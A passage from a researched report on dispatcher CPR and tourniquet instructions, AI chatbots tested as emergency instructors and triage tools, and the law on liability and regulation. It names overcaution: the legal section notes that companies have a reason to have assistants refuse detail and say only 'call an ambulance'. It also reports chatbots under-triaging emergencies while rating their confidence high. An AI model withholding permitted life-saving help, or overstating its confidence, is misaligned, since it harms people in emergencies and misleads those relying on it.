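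This is a sensible filter, but it works poorly for actions that are rare or forbidden. If every dispatcher tells callers not to use a tourniquet, dispatch records will contain few cases in which a caller used one successfully. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and for tourniquets it came from the military and then from tests on an artificial leg.

### Strong recommendations on very weak evidence

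ILCOR strongly recommends that dispatchers give CPR instructions for adults in cardiac arrest, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Guideline writers call this combination a "discordant" recommendation. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) explains that the strength of a GRADE recommendation reflects how confident the panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms. A panel can be confident of that without knowing how large the benefit is.

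ILCOR (2018) published an evidence-to-decision table, which records a panel's reasoning, for dispatcher-assisted CPR. The experts judged the benefits "large" and the harms "small", and concluded that the balance favoured instruction. They found no studies of cost-effectiveness and answered "don't know" on how instructions would affect equality of care. They justified their strong recommendation by citing a likely benefit in a life-threatening situation and a small risk of harm.

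The judgement about harm is less well documented than the one about benefit. The benefits row lists adjusted odds ratios from 1.32 to 1.81 for five outcomes, all favouring dispatcher-assisted CPR. The harms row repeats these figures and cites no study of injuries. It includes only a remark that rescuers may suffer trauma whether or not the patient survives. White's study of unneeded compressions had been available for eight years and would have supported describing the harm as "small".

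The accompanying statement, Olasveengen, Mancini and colleagues (2018), in *Emergency Care*, gives a different justification. Training the public had not raised rates of bystander CPR enough, and the task force wanted to emphasise that dispatchers could. In the studies it pooled, about 27 more patients in every 100 received bystander CPR when dispatchers offered instructions, before adjustment for other differences. This justification concerns how many patients receive CPR, so it supports the recommendation only if CPR from an instructed bystander saves lives.

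GRADE generally discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence but allows them in five situations. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes these as cases where a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. One is when a treatment may reduce deaths in a life-threatening situation and its side effects are "not prohibitive". The page's example is the World Health Organization's recommendation of the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza, which relied on indirect evidence from seasonal influenza.

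Dispatcher-assisted CPR fits this description well. If the instructions proved useless, the result would be some broken ribs and a lot of wasted effort.

However, the rule sets no figure for "prohibitive" and does not require good evidence about harm, so a panel could underestimate the harm and still follow the rule. It also assumes that the patient's life is in danger, but nearly half of the patients in White's study were not in cardiac arrest. The action threshold deals with both problems by requiring estimates of the harm and of how often dispatchers are wrong.

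The rule also fits less well when the alternative is another treatment, as in the strong recommendation by ILCOR to omit rescue breaths.

In another of the five situations, a panel may strongly recommend against a treatment, even on weak evidence, because it might cause catastrophic harm. MAGICapp gives the example of withholding testosterone from men with prostate cancer, because the hormone might spread the cancer. Tourniquets fit both situations, since severe bleeding can kill within minutes and a tourniquet can cause the loss of a limb. Version 13.2 puts the patient's life ahead of the limb, reversing the old ban's priority, and limits the risk to limbs by reserving tourniquet instructions for catastrophic bleeding.

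### The reasons that recur

The documents seldom set out a complete argument for an instruction, but the same considerations appear in many of them.

- How soon the patient could die without the instruction. This is the main argument for CPR and tourniquets, and for letting someone use another person's adrenaline.
- How bad the harm would be, and how quickly it would develop. An extra aspirin is a minor risk for most people, and a tourniquet can stay on for the length of an ordinary ambulance journey.
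- Whether the caller can identify the right patient. Spurting blood is easy to report, but nobody can distinguish a heart attack from an ulcer over the phone.
- Whether an untrained person can carry out the instruction with what is at hand. This is the IAED's objection to belts, and one reason why it tested its tourniquet script on volunteers.
- Whether the instruction would take time or attention from something more useful. Patterson advises against bleeding instructions for minor wounds because they can distract the caller from more serious problems.
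- Whether the task can wait for the crew. In Los Angeles County, callers leave a newborn's umbilical cord uncut and do not try to free someone trapped in machinery.
- Whether the caller would be in danger. Los Angeles County's instructions are to stay out of swift water, to leave if an attacker may still be near, and to touch an electrocuted patient only after confirming that the power is off.

Script writers weigh most of these against one another, so a rule that protects the patient often has an exception for when the patient faces a greater threat. They treat the caller's safety differently. Los Angeles County, for example, makes no exception to its rules on swift water and live electrical current, even if the patient will die.

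## Tests of AI systems as emergency instructors

AI systems can now state the steps of CPR more completely than dispatchers do on real calls, but nobody has yet shown that an AI assistant can get a frightened bystander to carry them out.

A good dispatcher recognises the emergency, makes sure help is on the way, states the right steps and gets the caller to do them. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on one of these abilities at a time. The evidence is strongest for stating the steps of CPR. It is mixed for recognising emergencies and sending users to emergency care, because systems do well on textbook cases but worse when the danger is less obvious. Almost no research directly tests whether AI systems can get bystanders to act. The closest experiment, in which people used chatbots to make medical decisions, had discouraging results.

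### ChatCPR and twelve recorded calls

In May 2026, Nimit Desai and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine on ChatCPR, an AI agent they had built to coach bystanders. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, they first gave simulated emergencies to six general models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral. The patients ranged from toddlers to elderly people, and the situations included a drowning and a collapse while jogging.

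The researchers scored each set of instructions on the share of steps it stated from each of two lists based on CPR guidelines. The "minimally viable" list covered the basics, such as where to press and how fast. The "maximally effective" list covered more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The models' scores ranged from 79% (Gemini) to 97% (Grok and Claude) on the basic steps, and from 61% (Llama) to 75% (ChatGPT) on the advanced ones.

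Desai and colleagues then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials and CPR best practice, and revised it to fix specific failures. It scored 100% on both lists in the same scenarios, but that result is weak evidence by itself because developers can tune a system to cases they already know. In a better test, the researchers compared ChatCPR's instructions with the dispatcher's for a separate set of 12 real 911 calls in which the dispatcher had coached the caller through CPR. The calls were publicly available and de-identified.

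| Instructor | Tested on | Basic steps stated | Advanced steps stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | Simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR | Simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| ChatCPR | 12 recorded calls | 100% | 99% |
| Dispatchers | 12 recorded calls | 85% | 63% |

The differences between ChatCPR and the dispatchers were statistically significant. ChatCPR's advantage was largest in assessing the patient, giving the depth and rate of compressions, and telling the caller to release the chest. The general models also scored higher than the dispatchers, but those scores are not directly comparable because the models were tested on tidy simulations and the dispatchers on real calls.

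The university's account does not identify who scored the instructions or mention whether they knew which came from a dispatcher. This matters because some of the scoring requires judgement, such as deciding whether "push down hard" counts as an instruction about depth.

No bystander acted on ChatCPR's instructions. The callers in the recordings had spoken only to a dispatcher, and everything they said after the first few seconds was partly a response to that dispatcher. The experiment therefore could not show whether callers would misunderstand ChatCPR, argue with it or hang up. The university's headline claim that the system is better at "guiding bystander resuscitation" goes further than the evidence.

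A low checklist score also doesn't always reflect a fault. A dispatcher who used the shorter "push hard and fast" wording, which got callers started sooner in one service, could lose points for leaving out the target rate and depth. Cameron Dezfulian, a co-author of the ChatCPR study, argues that missing 10 to 30% of steps can be the difference between life and death. That may be true if the missing step is the instruction to start compressions, but it is much less likely if it is the one about releasing the chest, and a percentage does not show which step was missed.

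Twelve calls are also too few to establish that the system is reliable. Even if ChatCPR would never fail on these twelve, it could still miss a basic step in as many as about one in five calls overall. The calls may not have been typical either, since emergency services and news outlets don't release recordings at random. In every call, a dispatcher had already decided to give CPR instructions, so the test could not measure how often ChatCPR would miss an arrest or start CPR on someone who had fainted.

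In *ChatCPR*, an interview about the study, Desai and two co-authors acknowledge most of what remains to be tested. They want trials with real callers to find out whether compressions start sooner and more patients survive. They also ask how panicked people would use an AI coach with children screaming in the background, and whether some would need pictures as well as a voice. They have released the whole system for others to use, and suggest building it into phone assistants such as Siri.

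### Chatbots before ChatCPR

The high scores for general models in 2026 are a large improvement on earlier results. In 2023, researchers at Mass General Brigham and two other institutions examined CPR directions from voice assistants. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* reports that the researchers recommended calling emergency services instead of relying on voice assistants. They studied voice assistants partly because dispatcher instructions are not available everywhere, and a phone might be the only source of help.

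Chatbots based on large language models were no better at first. For *Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Chatbots Fail to Generate Guideline-Consistent Content on Resuscitation*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) asked Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard 20 times each, in May 2023, what to do if someone is not breathing. They compared the answers with a checklist based on British resuscitation guidelines. On average, 9.5% of Bing's answers and 11.4% of Bard's fully met each item. The answers usually left out how deep and fast to press, as well as the instructions to start compressions early, continue them without interruption and fetch a defibrillator. In addition, 55% of Bard's answers contained plausible-sounding nonsense, which Birkun and Gautam considered a risk to the patient.

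A single typed question is a harsh test of an instructor, because a dispatcher would normally give the instructions over several minutes. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* summarises a study in which Birkun also tested Bing as a dispatcher. When the bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing, Bing failed in five of ten attempts to ask for the address, which is normally a dispatcher's first question. An assistant on a phone could perhaps supply the location automatically, but it would still have to connect the user to the emergency services.

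The same review describes a test of Bing's first-aid advice for heart attacks. Incorrect advice appeared in five of 20 answers for users in the United States, five of 20 for the Gambia and nine of 20 for India. In another study in the review, professionals and laypeople rated ChatGPT's answers about cardiac arrest. Professionals rated the answers' overall value at 4.0 out of 5, and laypeople, who are less able to notice missing instructions, rated it at 4.6.

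*Evaluation of correctness and reliability of GPT, Bard, and Bing chatbots' responses* (Aqavil-Jahromi, Eftekhari and colleagues, Scientific Reports, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing. The researchers gave each chatbot six scenarios from a practical life-support exam and repeated them a week later. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Can ChatGPT, Bing, and Bard save lives?*, GPT-4 gave 85% correct responses in the adult scenarios and Bard 60%. Infant scenarios were a particular weakness, with every chatbot scoring below 44%.

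Those infant scores are worrying because parents are among the most likely users. Kular and Kumar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, note that parents frequently turn to chatbots for urgent guidance, for example when a child is choking. The steps for a baby differ from those for an adult, and a chatbot trained mostly on advice about adults could easily give the wrong ones. ChatCPR's perfect score in simulations that included toddlers suggests that developers can fix this problem, but those simulations were also used to develop it.

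Aqavil-Jahromi's team also measured how well the two rounds of answers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 had the highest value, 0.65, and Bard the lowest, 0.36. The same emergency could therefore get a correct answer one week and a wrong one the next. A dispatcher can also depart from the script, but the script does not change from call to call. One emergency medicine professor scored all the answers, so some of the inconsistency could have come from the scoring.

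*Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (Birkun, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of AI advice to laypeople on CPR or first aid. Seventeen reported flaws in the advice. Eleven found incomplete instructions, 11 found inaccurate ones, and seven found superfluous guidance that was irrelevant or possibly harmful. Only one study tested spoken interaction, which a bystander would need while using both hands for chest compressions.

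The 89.5% is the share of studies that found any flaw, so a study with one incomplete answer counts the same as one in which every answer was wrong. Birkun led four of the 19 studies himself, which he declares. The review covers papers published up to 2025, and developers often replace a model before a journal has published a test of it, so the results don't show how current models perform. The review will remain useful as a guide to what to check for. An AI system can leave out a step or invent one, and a checklist that counts only correct steps will miss the invented ones.

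An AI system that gives good CPR instructions may still give poor ones for other emergencies. CPR instructions are short, widely published and fairly consistent. Advice on tourniquets has reversed within the past 15 years, and many older pages still contain the old advice never to use one. A model trained on both the old and new advice could repeat either. Overdose advice differs even among current sources, for instance on whether an untrained person should give breaths. Designers of a test for these instructions would first have to choose which protocol to follow, then write a checklist that includes prohibited or outdated steps as well as required ones.

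### Sending the user to emergency care

An assistant can help a great deal by telling someone to call an ambulance. In most tests of this ability, the system reads descriptions of patients, called vignettes, and rates how urgently each patient needs care. Under-triage means telling a patient to seek less urgent care than they need.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. OpenAI reported that within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot with 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each patient, the chatbot had to choose between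 monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

The most widely quoted result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each condition had a version with test results and one with symptoms only. The table shows how many responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The last figure was calculated from the totals.

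| Condition | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Most of the failures therefore came from one asthma patient, described repeatedly with small changes. The error is serious because asthma can kill within hours, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested it on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 responses.

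The asthma answers failed to allow for how quickly the patient might get worse. ChatGPT Health mentioned a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health handles classic presentations well but struggles when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to progress.

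In borderline cases, having a friend or relative play down the symptoms raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 changed recommendations stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. Dispatchers face a similar problem with misleading descriptions when a caller reports a seizure in someone whose heart has stopped.

ChatGPT Health was also supposed to display a banner linking to a crisis line when a user was at risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it included normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes covering five further scenarios. Getting a user to human help is the simplest thing an assistant has to do in such a case, and a safeguard that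 depends on irrelevant details cannot do it reliably.

Part of the 52% may result from how the researchers asked the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the prompt required a single letter from A to D and didn't let the system ask questions. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five general models, 25 times with the forced choice of letter and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. With the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models did so in both formats.

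The pattern changed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, six models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. All of the under-triaged free-text answers advised same-day care, which the scale counted as less than an emergency. When the models had to answer the same patient-style message with a letter, the figure was 21%. These results show that a percentage from one prompt is an unreliable estimate of how often people would get bad advice. They do not overturn Ramaswamy's results, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

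In 60% of the free-text answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard this as normal for a conversation, in which the patient would reply, but it works less well if the patient doesn't. Someone who underestimates severe bleeding, as many students in the video study did, could wrongly decide that "go now if it is severe" doesn't apply. A dispatcher asks the question and makes the decision, which is safer for a caller who is frightened or inexperienced.

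Newer models still under-triage some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 answered patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases, of which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini eight and Grok 11. Even ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8% would mean many missed emergencies if millions of people relied on it. Later models may do better, but confirming that would require repeating the test.

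An assistant's own confidence rating is a poor warning of such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave 112 psychiatric vignettes to 15 chatbots and asked each to rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and rated their confidence as high every time. Because 95.6% of all ratings were high, a developer could not use them to decide which cases to pass to a person.

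### A machine that listens for cardiac arrest

In all of these tests, someone had already written a clear description of the emergency. Recognising a cardiac arrest from a live call is harder, and the best evidence on it comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested a machine-learning model that analysed emergency calls. The model estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second and could display an alert on the dispatcher's screen, but it did not talk to callers.

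*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of these alerts that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Calls that the model flagged as possible arrests were randomly assigned to either show the dispatcher an alert or not. Among the 654 confirmed arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with alerts and 90.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without.

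Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model by itself detected 85.0% of 1,110 arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the trial calls where dispatchers could see its alerts, it was also about 20 seconds faster than they were. However, showing them the alerts did not clearly lead them to recognise more arrests.

The trial had little room to find an improvement. The researchers chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But they enrolled only calls in which the model suspected an arrest, and dispatchers recognised most of those arrests too. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5%, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The result is compatible with a worthwhile gain of up to about seven points.

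Blomberg and colleagues suggest that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and that more training might help. Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, since more than 80% of the alerts in the trial were false. Following every alert would have identified 54 arrests that the dispatchers missed, but it would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to another 1,519 patients who were not in arrest and had received a lesser response. About 3% of the patients across both groups were in arrest, which is below the 6% threshold calculated earlier for starting compressions. This comparison is rough, because dispatchers sometimes send a full response without recognising an arrest. Still, it suggests that an alert should prompt the dispatcher to ask about breathing again, which takes a few seconds, before telling the caller to start CPR.

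Because of downtime, the model in the trial processed only about three-quarters of the calls that Copenhagen received. Dispatchers can manage without its alerts, but someone whose only instructor is an AI system would have nobody to fall back on during an outage.

Later research has not resolved whether such alerts help. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, lists a 2023 study in which Blomberg and colleagues analysed the system's errors after it had gone into use. It also lists systems from Sweden, Taiwan and South Africa, the last of which handled calls in four languages. All of these studies used past calls, so they can show whether a model would have detected an arrest, but Blomberg's trial suggests that detection alone may not change what the dispatcher does. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*,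 found only three studies on recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response.

### When a member of the public uses the chatbot

A dispatcher has training and can overrule a bad alert, but a member of the public who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem, interpret the answer and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this. With a group of doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, as if the situation had arisen at home.

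| Who made the decision | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The models' accuracy at naming the condition fell by about 60 percentage points once a person was involved, and their accuracy at choosing what to do fell by about 12. The second drop matters more in an emergency, because a bystander can call an ambulance without knowing the diagnosis. Even without a person involved, the models chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten.

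Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement than a chatbot. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the results more precisely, reporting that people with a chatbot were worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at deciding where to seek care. The results therefore support the conclusion for identifying conditions, but not quite for deciding where to seek care. The chatbots appear not to have helped with that decision, but there is no clear evidence that they made it worse.

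Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), the publisher's press release, reports that in 30 of the conversations, which the researchers read through, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. A single word, such as "suddenly" in the description of a headache, could also change an answer dramatically. Dispatchers' set questions help guard against the same problem, and a developer could build such questions into an assistant. ChatCPR's high scores for assessing the patient suggest that this is possible.

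The models in this experiment are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also reading about invented patients, with no one in danger and no physical task to perform. In a real emergency, some decisions would be easier, since most people would already know that a collapsed relative needs an ambulance, but talking to a chatbot would be much harder.

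Bean's team also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated conversations with artificial users predicted these failures. This is a strong reason for caution about ChatCPR, which researchers have tested only in simulations and on recordings of people talking to someone other than ChatCPR.

### Getting a frightened person to act

A dispatcher spends much of a CPR call persuading the caller to start CPR. Even experienced services fail to persuade many callers, and an AI instructor that stated every step correctly but persuaded fewer people could easily save fewer lives.

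Suppose that 80 of every 100 callers start compressions with a dispatcher, close to the share in Orpet's study, and 60 do with an AI system. The system's instructions would have to make each bystander's CPR a third more beneficial to make up for the 20 fewer people who start. Better advice on depth and release is unlikely to do that, especially as manikin studies have found that fuller or more forceful wording does not reliably improve compressions. Persuading as many people as a dispatcher does, and starting them 30 seconds sooner, would probably do more good than adding any step to the checklist.

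An AI voice may be fairly persuasive because, unlike a recording, it can reply to the caller and adjust its pace. Developers could also give it the phrases that work for dispatchers, such as "we are going to do CPR". Desai and his co-authors add that the underlying models already handle dozens of languages, which could help callers who struggle to understand a dispatcher.

People may find a machine easier to ignore than a person. In the stadium tourniquet trial, many participants did not use their flashcards or audio kits as intended. No study has shown whether people respond to a conversational system more as they would to a recording or to a live dispatcher.

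Researchers could test AI systems as emergency instructors without putting patients at risk. They could randomly assign untrained volunteers to get help from a dispatcher, an AI voice or no one, and have them treat a manikin in a noisy room with an actor playing a distressed relative. Instruments would record when compressions started, how deep they were and how long the volunteer kept going. Some volunteers should face a simulated patient who is only asleep or breathing oddly, so that researchers can also count cases of unnecessary CPR. Researchers should also count how many volunteers call an ambulance, because someone who gets fluent help from an assistant may delay calling.

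## Legal duties and AI developers' rules

American law gives good protection to bystanders who try to save someone, and considerable protection to dispatchers. AI developers have no comparable protection and generally no legal duty to help. Their own rules therefore largely determine what an assistant tells someone in an emergency.

### Bystanders

Most American states do not require a passer-by to help a stranger. But under ordinary negligence law, anyone who starts helping has to take reasonable care, and may be liable for making an injury worse. Every state has a Good Samaritan law meant to stop that risk from putting people off. Section 1799.102 of California's Health and Safety Code is fairly typical. A layperson who gives emergency care at the scene, in good faith and without payment, does not have to pay damages unless the conduct amounts to gross negligence or wilful or wanton misconduct.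 Gross negligence means an extreme departure from what a careful person would do, and cracking a rib during CPR would normally fall far short of that.

The exact wording of these laws can decide a case. In *Van Horn v. Watson*, a woman pulled a colleague out of a crashed car, and the colleague, who was left paralysed, sued her. In 2008 the California Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the statute protected only people who gave medical care. The legislature extended the protection to non-medical help the following year.

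A Good Samaritan law gives a bystander a defence against a lawsuit but doesn't prevent one, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be frightening and expensive. The law usually doesn't cover people who are paid to respond. Overdose laws, also called Good Samaritan laws, protect people from some drug charges if they call for help. These laws vary between states, which helps explain why some witnesses to overdoses avoid mentioning drugs to the dispatcher.

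Someone who gives CPR on an AI system's instructions probably has the same legal protection as someone who learned it on a course. Protection under California's statute depends on the bystander's conduct and good faith, and the statute does not require the instructions to come from an approved source. Mike Hogarth, a co-author of the ChatCPR study, was more cautious, telling UC San Diego that bystanders who perform CPR have strong protection against civil and criminal cases, but that how it extends to AI-enabled CPR still has to be addressed. The case would be harder if a bystander followed an obviously absurd instruction, or obeyed an assistant while a dispatcher on the line advised the opposite. A court might then have to decide whether trusting the assistant was itself grossly negligent.

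### Dispatchers

To win a negligence claim against a dispatcher, a patient or family must show that the dispatcher owed the patient a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused harm. Many American courts presume that a public emergency service owes its duty to the public as a whole, so an individual it failed cannot sue it. The main exception is when the service made that person a promise and the person relied on it. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar, and the 911 operator told her help was on its way but recorded the wrong address. She was killed, and New York's highest court upheld an award to her family.

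*Archie v. City of Racine* (1988) arose after a Wisconsin dispatcher told a woman who was breathing too fast to breathe into a paper bag, an instruction Los Angeles County's script now forbids, and did not send an ambulance. She died. A federal appeals court held that the US Constitution gave her no right to rescue services, so her family had to rely on state negligence law.

Many states also give dispatch services immunity by statute. Illinois's Emergency Telephone System Act, for example, protects public agencies and their employees from liability for damages over how they run the 911 system, except for wilful or wanton misconduct. Legal protection for bystanders has a similar exception.

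Even without immunity, a claim over missing CPR instructions would be hard to win. If 10% of patients survive without instructions and 14% with them, then of every 100 patients whose callers received none, 90 would die, and instructions would have saved four of those. The chance that the omission caused any one death is therefore about 4%, but courts normally require more than 50%. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in malpractice cases against doctors and hospitals.

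Some legislatures have therefore required the instructions directly. Wisconsin's 2017 Act 296, passed in 2018, requires dispatch centres that send ambulances to provide CPR instructions by telephone, either by training their own dispatchers or by transferring callers to a service with trained staff. Giving no instructions can then breach a statutory duty, and following an approved script is good evidence of reasonable care. This gives dispatchers a strong reason to read out even a line that seems out of place, like the old tourniquet warning that annoyed the caller with a cut eyebrow.

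### AI companies

A company that makes an AI assistant would struggle to use either protection. Under California's Good Samaritan law, it would have to argue that software running in a data centre had given care "at the scene", and that a business earning money from subscriptions or advertising had acted without compensation. Dispatcher immunity normally covers public agencies and those who work for them. A supplier whose system was part of a 911 centre might also be covered, but the maker of a consumer assistant almost certainly would not be.

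*AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, describes a "liability gap". The statutory immunities written for poison control centres and needle exchange workers do not cover chatbots, and neither do overdose Good Samaritan laws. The paper suggests that courts may turn to product liability, where the main issue is whether a product was defective. It cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court has ruled on whether a chatbot's words can be a defective product.

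The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

These rules give a cautious company a reason to have its assistant say only "call an ambulance". If the assistant gives a wrong instruction, the transcript can be used as evidence against the company. Refusing to give instructions may lead to more deaths, but a company with no duty to help strangers is unlikely to be liable for them. The arithmetic that makes it hard to sue a dispatcher for an omission would also protect the company.

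Doctors have less freedom to stay silent. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that courts expect them to warn patients about dangerous drug interactions, even with illegal drugs. It argues that teaching patients who use opioids how to prevent an overdose is within the standard of care and may be required by it, and proposes this as a model for governing AI. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because a doctor has accepted responsibility for the patient and an assistant's developer has not.

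### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, or to triage emergency patients. The Copenhagen model used to detect cardiac arrest in emergency calls would fit this description. Providers of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

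Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first.

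A general-purpose assistant probably falls outside the emergency entry. The test is the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and nobody sells ChatGPT or Claude as a system for handling emergency calls. Lewis Silkin also notes that not every AI system used in a listed sector is high-risk. But the entry's wording on triage is broad, so a company that advertised its assistant as able to decide who needs an ambulance would have a much weaker case that the entry doesn't apply.

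Whether ChatCPR would fall on the high-risk list depends largely on how it is used. If it only coached compressions after a dispatcher had recognised the arrest, it would arguably be neither classifying a call nor triaging a patient. If it decided whether the patient was in arrest, it probably would be doing one or the other. A consumer assistant outside the high-risk list must still let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

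### The US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but only if it supports health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, does not extend that exemption to software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. An AI sold to coach the public through CPR would therefore not qualify for the exemption.

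The FDA's separate policy on software and mobile apps is more lenient toward general education, and lists tutorials and training videos on first aid or CPR as examples of software that is not a device. The agency also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for some symptom checkers that advise users when to seek care. A live coach would probably be a device under this guidance because, unlike a tutorial, it responds to a particular patient's condition and tells the bystander what to do next. The FDA could still decide not to enforce the rules against it.

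The closest existing FDA category is CPR aids. The FDA puts aids that prompt the rescuer on hand position or timing in class I, its lowest-risk class, and aids that give feedback on compression quality in class II. Both definitions refer to rescuers with professional training. An AI that coaches people who have never done CPR does not clearly fit either definition, so its developer might have to ask the FDA for a new classification.

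General assistants are harder to classify because emergency instructions are a tiny part of what they do. Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models configured for healthcare, which, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), "do not replace professional medical judgment". Such disclaimers help a company's case, but regulators can also consider how the company promotes its product. If a developer built a CPR coach on one of these models, regulators would judge it on the coach's purpose, regardless of the model maker's disclaimers.

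### May an assistant refuse to help?

Anthropic has the clearest published rule for emergencies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, including in products built by other businesses, called operators. An operator can restrict Claude to the subject of its product. But whatever the operator's instructions, when there is a risk to human life Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or provide basic safety information, "even if it cannot go into more detail than this".

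If an airline uses Claude to answer booking questions and a customer types that her father has collapsed, Claude should at least tell her to call an ambulance, even if the airline has told it to discuss only flights. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not follow an operator's instructions if doing so would prevent users from getting help they urgently need. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

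Because of the "or" in the main rule, Claude can comply by referring the customer to emergency services without mentioning chest compressions. The rule prohibits leaving her with no help at all, but it does not guarantee her any instructions while she waits.

OpenAI's commitment is worded more broadly but covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require them to, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases".

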